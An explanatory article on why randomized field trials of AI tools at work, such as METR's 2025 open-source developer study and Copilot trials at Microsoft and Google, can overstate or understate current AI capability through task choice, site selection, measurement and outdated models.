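# Why field trials of AI at work can misstate what current AI can do

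## What a trial of AI at work measures

A field trial of AI at work is an experiment that measures how access to an AI tool changes the performance of people doing real work. Researchers provide the tool to some participants, or for some of their tasks, and compare the results with work done without it. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists who run experiments on AI and human performance. The paper lists software development, legal services, customer service and academic research among the fields that such work has covered. Firms use trial results when deciding whether to buy a tool, and forecasters use them when estimating how soon AI will speed up the economy, or AI research itself.

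Each trial measures one group of people using one set of tools. AI models improve within months, so a result can be correct for what the researchers measured and still give a wrong idea of what AI can do by the time someone reads it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that a model answers without human participants, so anyone with access to a new model can run an old benchmark on it. In a trial, though, testing another model means recruiting another group of people, as one specialist told Paskov and colleagues.

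### Random assignment

Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task at the same moment both with and without AI. A trial therefore uses a control group, the people or tasks without AI, to estimate the outcome that can't be observed. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard textbook on experiments in the social sciences, treats finding a good substitute for that missing outcome as a central task of all research into causes.

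A control group is useful only if it otherwise resembles the group with AI. Workers who choose to use AI tend to be more skilled or more motivated than those who don't, so comparing the two would overstate the tool's effect. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers avoid this by choosing at random who gets AI. This makes the two groups similar on average, even in qualities that nobody thought to measure. Random assignment, usually credited to the statistician Ronald Fisher, began in agricultural research in the 1920s.

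A hypothetical insurance company with 40 claims handlers could randomly give 20 of them an AI assistant for three months and compare their handling times with those of the other 20. The unit of randomization would then be the person. The company could instead toss a coin for each incoming claim to decide whether the handler uses the assistant. Each handler would then work on some claims with the assistant and others without it, and the unit of randomization would be the task.

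Randomizing tasks yields more information from a small group, because each handler serves as his or her own comparison and a few unusually fast people cannot skew the result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomized tasks among only 16 programmers. The drawback of randomizing tasks is that one condition can affect the other. A handler who learns a better way of reading medical reports from the assistant will use it on the next claim too, with or without AI. A trial that switches AI on and off from claim to claim also cannot show much about a handler who reorganizes the whole week around the tool. Randomizing people is better for measuring those slower changes, but it takes more participants.

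### Completion time and speed

Suppose the average claim takes 60 minutes without AI and 54 minutes with it. The change in completion time, in the form that Becker and colleagues use, is

change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

which here gives 54 ÷ 60 − 1, or −10%. A negative number means that AI saved time. People often call such a figure a "10% speedup", although, as Becker and colleagues themselves note, speed is a rate and the figure is a percentage of time. The speed ratio turns the fraction over:

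speed ratio = average time without AI ÷ average time with AI = 1 ÷ (1 + change in completion time)

For the insurance company it is 60 ÷ 54, or 1.11. The two measures are close for small effects, but the gap widens as the effect grows.

| Change in completion time | Speed ratio | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| +100% | 0.50 | 120 minutes |
| +19% | 0.84 | 71 minutes |
| 0% | 1.00 | 60 minutes |
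| −18% | 1.22 | 49 minutes |
| −50% | 2.00 | 30 minutes |
| −90% | 10.00 | 6 minutes |

A change in task time from −80% to −90% is only 10 percentage points, but it doubles the speed ratio from 5 to 10. Anyone extrapolating a trend should know which measure it uses.

"Uplift" is the general word for the change in human performance, positive or negative, that access to AI causes. The word suggests improvement, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments that measure this change, avoids the term.

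The formula measures the effect of allowing AI, which can differ from the effect of using it. If handlers opened the assistant on only half of the claims where it was allowed, and permission alone has no effect, then an average saving of 6 minutes across those claims means an average of 12 minutes on the ones where they used it. The 6-minute figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to pay for licences, since its staff will also leave the tool closed some of the time, while the 12-minute figure shows what the tool does when people use it.

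### Five inputs to one number

It helps to write the measured effect as a function:

uplift = f(model and tool, users' skill, workers, tasks and setting, date)

The list adapts one from Shadish and colleagues, who follow the psychologist Lee Cronbach in describing any experiment by its units, treatments, observations and settings, and who sometimes add time. In a trial of AI at work, the treatment is a model and the software around it. Skill with AI is listed separately because it can change while the workers stay the same. For example, a handler with 20 years of experience in insurance may have used chatbots for only a week.

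A trial's date matters even when the model is held fixed, because the control group's tools change over time. One specialist pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that a control group always has some technology. Programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants, so the effect of an assistant is measured relative to code completion. If ordinary search engines and office programs come to include AI, the measured gap between "with AI" and "without AI" can shrink even as AI improves.

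A trial covers a narrow range of combinations of the five inputs, usually with more than one worker and more than one kind of task. Shadish and colleagues call most experiments highly localized, each taking place at "a particular point in time that rapidly becomes history". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template sentence that requires authors to state which combinations their trial covered. For the insurance company it would read roughly like this: among these 40 handlers, working on this company's claims in the spring of 2026, permission to use this version of the assistant changed average handling time by −10% compared with the usual software, and any wider claim needs further evidence. The sentence is clumsy, and in a headline it will become "AI makes insurance staff 10% faster", which omits all five inputs.

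### Internal, construct and external validity

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of the same textbook, define validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Validity is a property of the conclusions people draw, not of a study's design, so people can draw a sound conclusion about last year's software and an unsound one about this year's from the same trial. Of the four types of validity they distinguish, statistical conclusion validity matters least here. It concerns how large and how reliable the measured association is, which researchers usually report with a confidence interval, the range that expresses an estimate's sampling uncertainty.

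Internal validity is whether the treatment caused the observed difference. If claims handlers in the control group secretly paste their claims into a chatbot on their phones, both groups are using AI, so the gap between them narrows and the trial understates the assistant's effect.

Construct validity concerns whether the general terms used in a study accurately describe what it tested and measured. Lines of code, for example, are a poor measure of programming output, because an AI tool can produce longer code that does nothing more. The name of the treatment can also be too broad, as when a team tests a single model but reports the effect of "AI assistance". The name becomes even less precise if the supplier updates the model halfway through the trial. Such an update is also a problem of intervention fidelity, which concerns whether participants received the same system from start to finish.

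A trial's causal finding has external validity if it also holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers. The researchers estimated that AI features cut time spent on a complex programming task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. They warned against assuming that an effect found with Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 would hold for other tools or later dates.

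Random assignment greatly improves a trial's internal validity but does not directly improve its external validity. It may even reduce external validity, because the workplaces and workers willing to accept random assignment are not representative of all workplaces and workers. The results of a perfectly executed trial can also be out of date.

Trials can either understate or overstate what current AI can do. They usually understate it when the model is older, the users are unpractised, or control participants use AI despite being told not to. Short, tidy tasks and users' early enthusiasm for a new tool can make AI look better than it is in ordinary work. Control participants' reactions to not having AI can bias the result in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists both participants who lose heart, which inflates AI's apparent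 benefit, and participants who work harder to prove that they can manage without it, which hides some of the benefit. Correcting a trial's result therefore requires knowing which flaw it has and how large that flaw is.

### What the reader wants to know

People look to the same trial result to answer three different questions: how much AI now helps the workers in the trial, how much it would help workers who had learned to use it well, and what the model can do alone.

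At the insurance company, the answers could differ widely. Handlers in their first weeks with the assistant save 6 minutes a claim. A colleague with a year of practice, who knows which documents to give it and which answers to check, might save 20. The model might be able to settle some simple claims without a handler, but the trial would never show this because company rules require a person to read every file.

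A trial of AI at work measures how much AI benefits its present users. Paskov and colleagues report one specialist's complaint that studies often fail to distinguish this from the benefit a few years later, when people have become much better at using AI. Another specialist expected complete novices to show little uplift at first but to do better after six months of learning. A high score on a benchmark, which tests the model alone, does not imply that the model's users perform better at their jobs. How much of its ability a model shows depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing effort and skill that people bring to it.

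A forecaster of AI progress mostly needs the figure for skilled users. Part of the gap between novices and skilled users will close with practice, even without a better model, so taking the novices' figure as the measure of the technology mistakes a temporary lag for a limit. Trends in the figure for present users are also hard to interpret. If one trial finds a speed ratio of 1.1 and another, a year later, finds 1.3, either the models or the users may have improved, and those two explanations lead to different forecasts. The figure for skilled users is also the relevant one for estimating how much AI speeds up AI research, because AI researchers are among the most practised users.

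When forecasting work that people will hand over to AI entirely, the model's ability on its own matters more than its benefit to present users, because the time saved no longer depends on how fast a person can read and correct. The benefit to present users is still the right figure for predicting, say, next year's output at an ordinary insurance company.

### Reweighting and extrapolation

A reader who cares about a different combination from the one observed in a trial can adjust the result in two ways, one much stronger than the other.

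Suppose the 60-minute average in the invented trial covered equal numbers of simple and complex claims. Simple claims took 40 minutes without AI and 24 with it. Complex claims took 80 minutes without AI and 84 with it, because handlers lost time correcting the assistant. At another branch of the company, 80% of claims are simple. Its expected average is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48 minutes without AI, and 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 84 = 36 minutes with it. That is a 25% reduction in completion time, compared with 10% in the trial.

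This method, called reweighting, corrects for a different mix of people or tasks. Every number in it except the new mix comes from the trial. It assumes that a simple claim in one branch is like a simple claim in the other. It also works only for the kinds of people and tasks that the trial included. If the company had tested the assistant only on simple claims, reweighting could not have produced a figure for complex ones.

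No handler in the trial used a newer model, so there are no observations of one to give more weight to. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEA-Time* that moving a trial result to a different population can often rely on reweighting, but moving it to a different time is extrapolation and needs an assumption about how effects change. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) points out that the unaided side of the comparison is missing too, because nobody has yet observed how people will perform in the future without the treatment.

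Parikh and colleagues show that assuming gradual change still leaves a wide range of possible effects. If the average outcome in each group can drift by at most L per month, and the nearest trial of the treatment is Δ months away, the range of effects compatible with the data is at least 2LΔ wide. For a treatment that had an effect of 6 minutes in the trial, a drift of up to 2 minutes a month and a gap of nine months give a range at least 36 minutes wide.

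The simplest version of their method gives a more precise answer by making a stronger assumption, that the passage of time multiplies all effects by the same factor. Researchers can estimate this factor from another comparison they ran at both dates. If the company had tested AI for drafting letters with both the old and new models, and the saving had risen from 5 minutes to 10, the factor would be 2. The predicted saving on claims would then rise from 6 minutes to 12, a 20% reduction in completion time.

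This assumption is doubtful for AI. Parikh and colleagues call it less credible when each treatment changes over time in its own way. Their method also carries one unchanged treatment to a new date, whereas a new model is a new treatment. For example, AI slowed the handlers by 4 minutes on each complex claim, so doubling the effect implies that a better model would slow them by 8. A single positive factor can change the size of a slowdown but can't turn it into a saving. The general version of the method can avoid this problem because it allows several factors, but it needs several comparisons that span both dates.

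Other assumptions about the new model give different results. If it only removes the loss on complex claims, the average time with AI falls to 52 minutes, a change of −13%. If it halves the time handlers need with AI on both kinds of claim, the average falls to 27 minutes, a change of −55%. The trial of the old model is equally consistent with all of these assumptions.

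## The choice of tasks and workplaces

Between 2022 and early 2025, randomized trials of AI tools for programmers found changes in completion time ranging from a 56% cut to a 19% increase. The increase came from the trial with the newest models, even though AI models improved over those years. The trials also differed in who took part, what work they did and how the researchers measured it, and these differences probably explain much of the spread.

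### METR's trial of early 2025

The 19% increase comes from a trial that Becker and colleagues ran for Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects were about ten years old on average. Each project's code and its history are kept in a repository, and the average repository contained more than 1.1 million lines. On average, the programmers had worked on their repositories for five years and had made about 1,500 changes each.

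Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. If the tasks had not been defined first, a developer with an AI assistant might have split one job into three, so that each piece looked quick, and this distortion would have been hard to detect.

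On the AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were frontier models in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the work. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but not generative AI. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

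METR paid developers $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry. But the researchers feared that a bonus for each finished task would lead them to split tasks or lower their standards. The rate was the same with and without AI, so hourly pay would distort the comparison only if it changed the pace of work more in one condition than in the other.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. Allowing AI raised completion time by 19% (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings.

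The result is fairly reliable for these particular tasks. Timings from the screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, and the developers' own reports on the same tasks gave 24%. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings that the team checked for it. They didn't prompt a model in about 16% of the recordings where AI was allowed.

### Adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a much larger slowdown, 34%. This figure is inflated because the coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a sample this small (p = 0.28).

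Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one variable while holding another constant:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, used as a measure of difficulty, and ε is the variation that AI and F do not explain. Because the equation includes F, β measures the effect of allowing AI on tasks with the same forecast. The change in completion time is exp(β) − 1, so the reported +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss cannot have influenced the forecasts, and adjusting for them does not introduce a new bias.

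A rough calculation by hand comes close to the regression's result. The AI-allowed tasks were forecast to take 116 ÷ 106 = 1.09 times as long as the other tasks, and 1.34 ÷ 1.09 is 1.23, a slowdown of 23%. The regression also uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of a few very long tasks.

Every estimation method the researchers tried showed a slowdown, but the confidence interval became somewhat wider when they allowed for chance in which developers took part as well as in which tasks were included. The original interval started at +2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not produce the large time saving everyone expected, but weaker evidence that it made these developers slower.

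### Why AI may have slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence on the other ten. One of the five was the developers' own optimism, since people who believe that a tool saves them a fifth of their time will keep using it. Using AI was optional, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the effect should then have been no worse than zero.

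The other four concern the work and how well the AI of the time could do it. The evidence is most direct for familiarity with the task. For the second half of the tasks, developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with that type of work and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do largely from memory. One developer, who was setting up Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) for the first time, estimated that it would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a very specialized part of a project, saw no way for an AI agent to do that work better.

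The size of the repositories also seems to have mattered. Developers described AI making unwanted edits in distant parts of the code, which they then had to find and remove. Much of what they knew about these projects was also not written down. For example, a maintainer may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because some users still have data in an old format. The model doesn't have that information unless somebody types it in.

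The AI's low reliability added to the developers' work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and 56% of the developers reported often having to make major changes to AI-written code. On tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The projects also had strict standards. In preliminary tests on some of the same repositories, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without human help could often write the core of a solution, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

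These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for the overall result. Dividing 246 tasks in many ways will produce some striking differences by chance, and Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative. Their evidence on repository size and unwritten knowledge comes from developers' comments and comparisons with other studies, not from an experiment comparing large and small projects. It is also unclear whether much longer practice with the tools, or more computing effort per request, would have changed the result.

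The distinction between the setting and the AI matters to anyone applying the result later. A maintainer with five years on a project will still know it well when the next model is released, but the 44% acceptance rate was measured with models from early 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

Developers in the trial were also to submit tasks of no more than two hours and to break up longer ones where they could. They described the resulting tasks as ordinary work, but from the small end of the range. The sample excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Short, clearly defined tasks tend to suit AI, which would make it look better than it would across developers' work as a whole. But they also suit an expert who already knows where to make the change, which leaves AI less to contribute. Becker and colleagues could not tell which effect was larger. They note that their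 results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Trials that found gains

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had earlier reported a much more favourable result in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers through the online marketplace Upwork and gave about half of them GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. All the participants were asked to write the same toy web server in JavaScript. It only had to read a request as text and return the right response, without handling any network traffic. Participants were finished when their code passed 12 automatic tests, which they could see from the start.

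In Peng and colleagues' trial, the 35 people in each group who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without. Copilot users therefore took 56% less time (confidence interval 21% to 89%), a speed ratio of 2.26. Participants earned $160 if they finished within half an hour and $20 if they took more than two and a half hours, which gave them a strong incentive to accept the first code that passed the tests. The researchers did not measure code quality beyond those tests.

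Paradis and colleagues wanted their trial at Google in the summer of 2024 to be closer to company work. Engineers started with ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code. They had to add a service that recorded messages in Google's internal storage system, then update and run the tests. Some engineers had AI features that could complete code, adapt pasted code and turn written instructions into code. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for those without the features. After adjustment for working habits and seniority, the estimated saving was the 21% mentioned earlier, with a confidence interval for the change in time from about −40% to +3%. The data are therefore compatible with a large saving, but also just about compatible with none.

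In both of these trials the researchers set the task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed trials in which developers did their normal jobs. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest, at various times between September 2022 and December 2023. The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a package of changes that a developer submits for review, and companies often treat it as a unit of finished work.

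Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points (a confidence interval of roughly +6% to +46%). The increase was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, but only Microsoft's estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. If the size of a pull request and the hours worked stayed the same, 26% more output would mean that developers worked 1.26 times as fast and completed each pull request in 21% less time.

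That estimate applies to developers who took up the tool because their company offered it, whereas METR's 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers invited had signed up after two weeks. The effect of offering Copilot at Microsoft and Accenture was an increase of about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The best-known study outside programming is *Generative AI at work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), which followed customer support agents at a large company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more customer problems per hour, according to the figure that Cui and colleagues cite. The company did not choose at random which agents got the tool first, so the study depends more than a randomized trial does on the two groups being otherwise comparable.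 Less experienced agents gained more, as the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* also emphasizes.

| Study | AI tool and period | Workers and work | Outcome measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 95 freelancers, one toy web server | Time to pass 12 tests | −56% time |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, one set task in unfamiliar code | Time on task | −21% time |
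| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022–2023 | 4,867 developers at three companies, ordinary work | Pull requests per week | +26% output |
| *Generative AI at work* | Chat assistant, 2020–2021 | Customer support agents, ordinary work | Problems resolved per hour | +14% output |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 16 open-source developers, 246 tasks in familiar code | Time per task, including review changes | +19% time |

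These results are all for tools that have since been replaced, but they are still useful for understanding how the choice of task, worker and measure can affect a result.

### How a trial can overstate the gain

Researchers who invent a task have to make it short and self-contained, with a clear test of success, so that they can give it to dozens of people and compare their times. AI also works best on tasks like these. The Economic Innovation Group (2024), an American think tank, observed that in many early experiments the model could do the assigned task with little or no human input. Becker and colleagues add that simple web servers are probably common in the text models learn from, which gives AI an advantage it would not have in a company's private code. An invented task also has no history, so nobody has to preserve an old data format or satisfy a reviewer who has looked after the project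 for a decade.

A set task mostly overstates the gain from AI for people who know their code well. It may be fairly realistic for someone writing a small program from scratch. Peng and colleagues presented their result as an estimate for one standardized task and noted that benefits could vary across other tasks.

A trial with many inexperienced workers can also show a larger average gain than experts would get. At Microsoft, the estimated increase in pull requests was 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones, but these estimates are imprecise, and a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13). Peng and colleagues also found larger benefits for less experienced programmers. At Google, more senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, though that difference could also be due to chance.

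Some of this disagreement may come from treating two kinds of experience as one. The freelancers who wrote the web server had been programming for six years on average, so few of them were beginners, but they had no experience with the particular code because it did not exist yet. The engineers at Google knew the company's systems but not the files they were working on. METR's developers had both general skill and years of work on the same code. The trials fit the idea that familiarity with the code reduces the benefit of AI more than general skill does, although five studies with different tools cannot establish it.

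The outcome measure can create an apparent gain even when workers and tasks are realistic. If a developer who used to submit one large pull request a week now submits two half-sized ones, because an AI assistant makes it easy to write up each change, the count doubles without any increase in work. Cui and colleagues argue that company habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of submissions after developers adopted Copilot, which is evidence against a large increase in poor work. At Accenture, however, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 17%.

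In METR's trial, developers on tasks with AI allowed wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take without AI. They also took about 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 1.47 ÷ 1.19 = 1.24 times as many lines per hour actually worked. A researcher who measured lines per hour would have reported a 24% gain from the same trial that found a 19% slowdown. The difference in lines was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and some of the extra code may have been useful. A few developers said that AI had led them to do more than the task required.

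Counting output can also hide a gain. Programmers spend only part of their week writing code, and Cui and colleagues point out that they need not use the time they save on it to write more. A developer who finishes early and spends the afternoon helping a colleague adds nothing to their own pull request count.

### Which workplaces take part

Researchers can run a trial only in organizations that agree to host it. If those organizations differ from the rest in ways that change the effect of the treatment, the results will be misleading even when every trial is sound. Economists call this site selection bias.

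Nobody has tested the same AI tool in enough workplaces to measure the bias directly, but an energy-saving programme gives an idea of its possible size. The American company Opower sent households letters comparing their electricity use with that of their neighbours. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected 111 randomized trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million households. It used detailed data on about 508,000 households from the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101, adjusting for differences in income, housing and other characteristics.

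The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Press reports at the time put the savings at around 2% of electricity use, so the error was between a fifth and a third of the advertised effect. Utilities had begun with households that used a lot of electricity and so had more to save. Regions with more environmentally minded residents had also adopted the programme sooner, and those residents responded more strongly to the letters.

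Allcott also describes a comparable case in medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck accepted only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But death rates were higher at hospitals that had not taken part, and drugs might have been better for some patients there.

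The bias can run in the other direction. An organization that likes to experiment may already have many good programmes in place, which leaves less for a new one to improve.

Similar pressures exist in AI trials. Microsoft, which owns Copilot's maker, GitHub, ran its trial with early access to the tool. Google tested features that its staff had built for its own systems, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk in evaluating their own team's products. Both companies employ skilled programmers who work with well-kept code and standard procedures. An ordinary firm with disorganized files and an understaffed IT department may gain less, at least at first.

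Accenture abandoned a second trial of Copilot when layoffs hit 42% of the participants, which left no record of who had used the tool. Cui and colleagues excluded the trial from their main estimate because of the missing data. With cautious assumptions about who had used it, they calculated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. That estimate is far too uncertain to mean much by itself, but including the trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. Companies in turmoil are less likely to finish a trial, so published results will tend to come from more stable ones.

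Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. A workplace that has reorganized itself around AI will hesitate to take it away from a control group. Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. METR studied experienced developers on established projects because earlier research had neglected them, but this meant choosing people whom AI of that time could help relatively little.

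Applying a result from one workplace to another requires assuming that AI has the same effect on similar people and tasks in both. With many workplaces the assumption can be weaker, because differences between them may cancel out, but only if the choice of workplaces is close to random. A larger number does not guarantee that. Even with all 111 trials, Allcott doubted that an unbiased prediction for the whole country was possible. Extrapolating from trials at other sites was still more informative than a non-experimental estimate from the site itself, so the bias is a poor reason to give up on trials.

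### Reweighting familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Differences in the mix of tasks are easier to correct, by reweighting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI changes completion time by +25% on tasks in code that developers know well and by −20% on tasks in unfamiliar code. A team of long-serving maintainers spends 80% of its time on familiar code, while a team of contractors spends only 30%:

maintainers: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × (−20%) = +16%

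contractors: 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × (−20%) = −6.5%

The tool has the same effect on each kind of task for both teams, but overall it slows the maintainers down and speeds the contractors up. A team that spends 44% of its time on familiar code would break even. The headline result would have been that AI makes programmers slower if the trial had taken place among the maintainers, and faster if it had taken place among the contractors.

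The weights have to be shares of working time without AI, which may differ from shares of tasks. If each unfamiliar task takes twice as long as a familiar one, a team whose tasks are 80% familiar spends only 67% of its time on the familiar ones. The expected change is then 0.67 × 25% + 0.33 × (−20%), or about +10% instead of +16%.

Reweighting also tends to increase the uncertainty when it shifts weight to tasks that were rare in the trial. Suppose the trial included many familiar tasks and few unfamiliar ones, so the margins of error are 10 percentage points for the +25% and 25 points for the −20%. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the maintainers is the square root of (0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 25)², or about 9 points, so the trial would still be fairly informative about them. For the contractors the margin is about 18 points. Their −6.5% could be anything from −24% to +11%, so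 they could not tell from the trial whether AI helped them.

METR's data contain few tasks much longer than two hours and no projects started from scratch, so reweighting cannot produce a usable figure for either. The −56% from the web server experiment is a poor substitute because it comes from different people, who used a different tool and were paid in a way that rewarded speed.

The categories may also be too coarse. METR's trial did not assign familiarity at random, and the tasks that developers knew best may have differed from the others in ways the ratings did not capture. For example, a familiar task in a project with strict reviewers differs from one in a project without them. Adjustment can use only recorded characteristics, and a World Bank blog post about Allcott's work called it notoriously difficult to observe all the relevant ones.

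AI may also change the mix of tasks. If it makes unfamiliar work easier, the maintainers may take on projects they used to avoid, and their 80/20 split will no longer describe how they spend their time. One developer in METR's trial reported making some tedious changes only because AI was available to help.

Reweighting also cannot update an old result for newer models, because the +25% and −20% would still describe only the model the developers used.

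## Model versions that are outdated by publication

By the time most people read about a trial, AI companies have released better models than the one its participants used, and the way people use AI may also have changed. Trial results therefore usually understate how useful AI currently is. The size of the error is hard to estimate because the best measures of progress track what models can do alone, while trials measure what people get done with them.

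### Four stages of delay

Four periods add up to the age of a result:

age = preparation + data collection + analysis and review + time since publication

Between a model's release and the first data, researchers have to pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. A four-person team spent more than a year on all the work for a laboratory biology trial that METR describes, and companies launched four frontier models while the trial was running. Preparation makes a result more outdated only if the researchers choose a model early. In METR's trial with open-source programmers, participants could use any tool, so they could switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet soon after Anthropic released it in February 2025. A company testing its own assistant, however, has to choose a model and build the product before the trial can begin.

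Data collection takes an afternoon per person for a set task and months for ordinary work. The time needed for analysis and review varies even more. Economists often wait years for a journal to accept a paper, and the data get older during that time even if reviewers improve the analysis. After publication, people go on citing a result for as long as they find it useful. Cui and colleagues' 2025 paper, for example, cites the customer support study, whose data come from 2020 and 2021.

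These delays affect careful studies most. Paskov and colleagues point out that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years, and both the tool and the question people want answered can change in that time.

### Six trials and the models of their time

For each trial, the table lists the models that were at the frontier when the researchers collected the data and when they first published a full paper.

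| Trial | Model or tool | Data collected | Frontier models at the time | First full paper | Frontier models by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative AI at work* | Chat assistant built on a GPT-3 model | 2020–2021 | GPT-3 | April 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | May–June 2022 | GPT-3.5 | February 2023 | GPT-3.5 |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | September 2022–December 2023 | GPT-3.5, then GPT-4 | September 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview |
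| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools | Summer 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Mostly February–March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | o3, Claude Opus 4 |
| Biology trial described by METR | Chatbots of mid-2025 | Summer 2025 | o3, Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

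The customer support study has the longest delay. Its working paper came out about two years after the data ended and a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* printed the final version in May 2025, when the tool's underlying model was almost five years old. Google's researchers, by contrast, published within a few months.

How much a publication delay matters depends on its timing as well as its length. Peng and colleagues published about eight months after their experiment, when GPT-3.5 was still the best model available to the public. GPT-4 replaced it the following month. A trial can also use a model weaker than the best available from the start, because companies often build products on cheaper or faster models.

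### How far the frontier moves

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how much capability field trials miss because of these delays. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time.

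Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

where t is the time a human needs, p is the model's chance of success, α reflects the model's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). The models' release dates do not enter the equation. The steady doubling appears only when METR plots each model's horizon against its release date.

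Progress has sped up. In January, METR (2026) reported that the horizon in its original data doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

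A delay of 12 months therefore contains 12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
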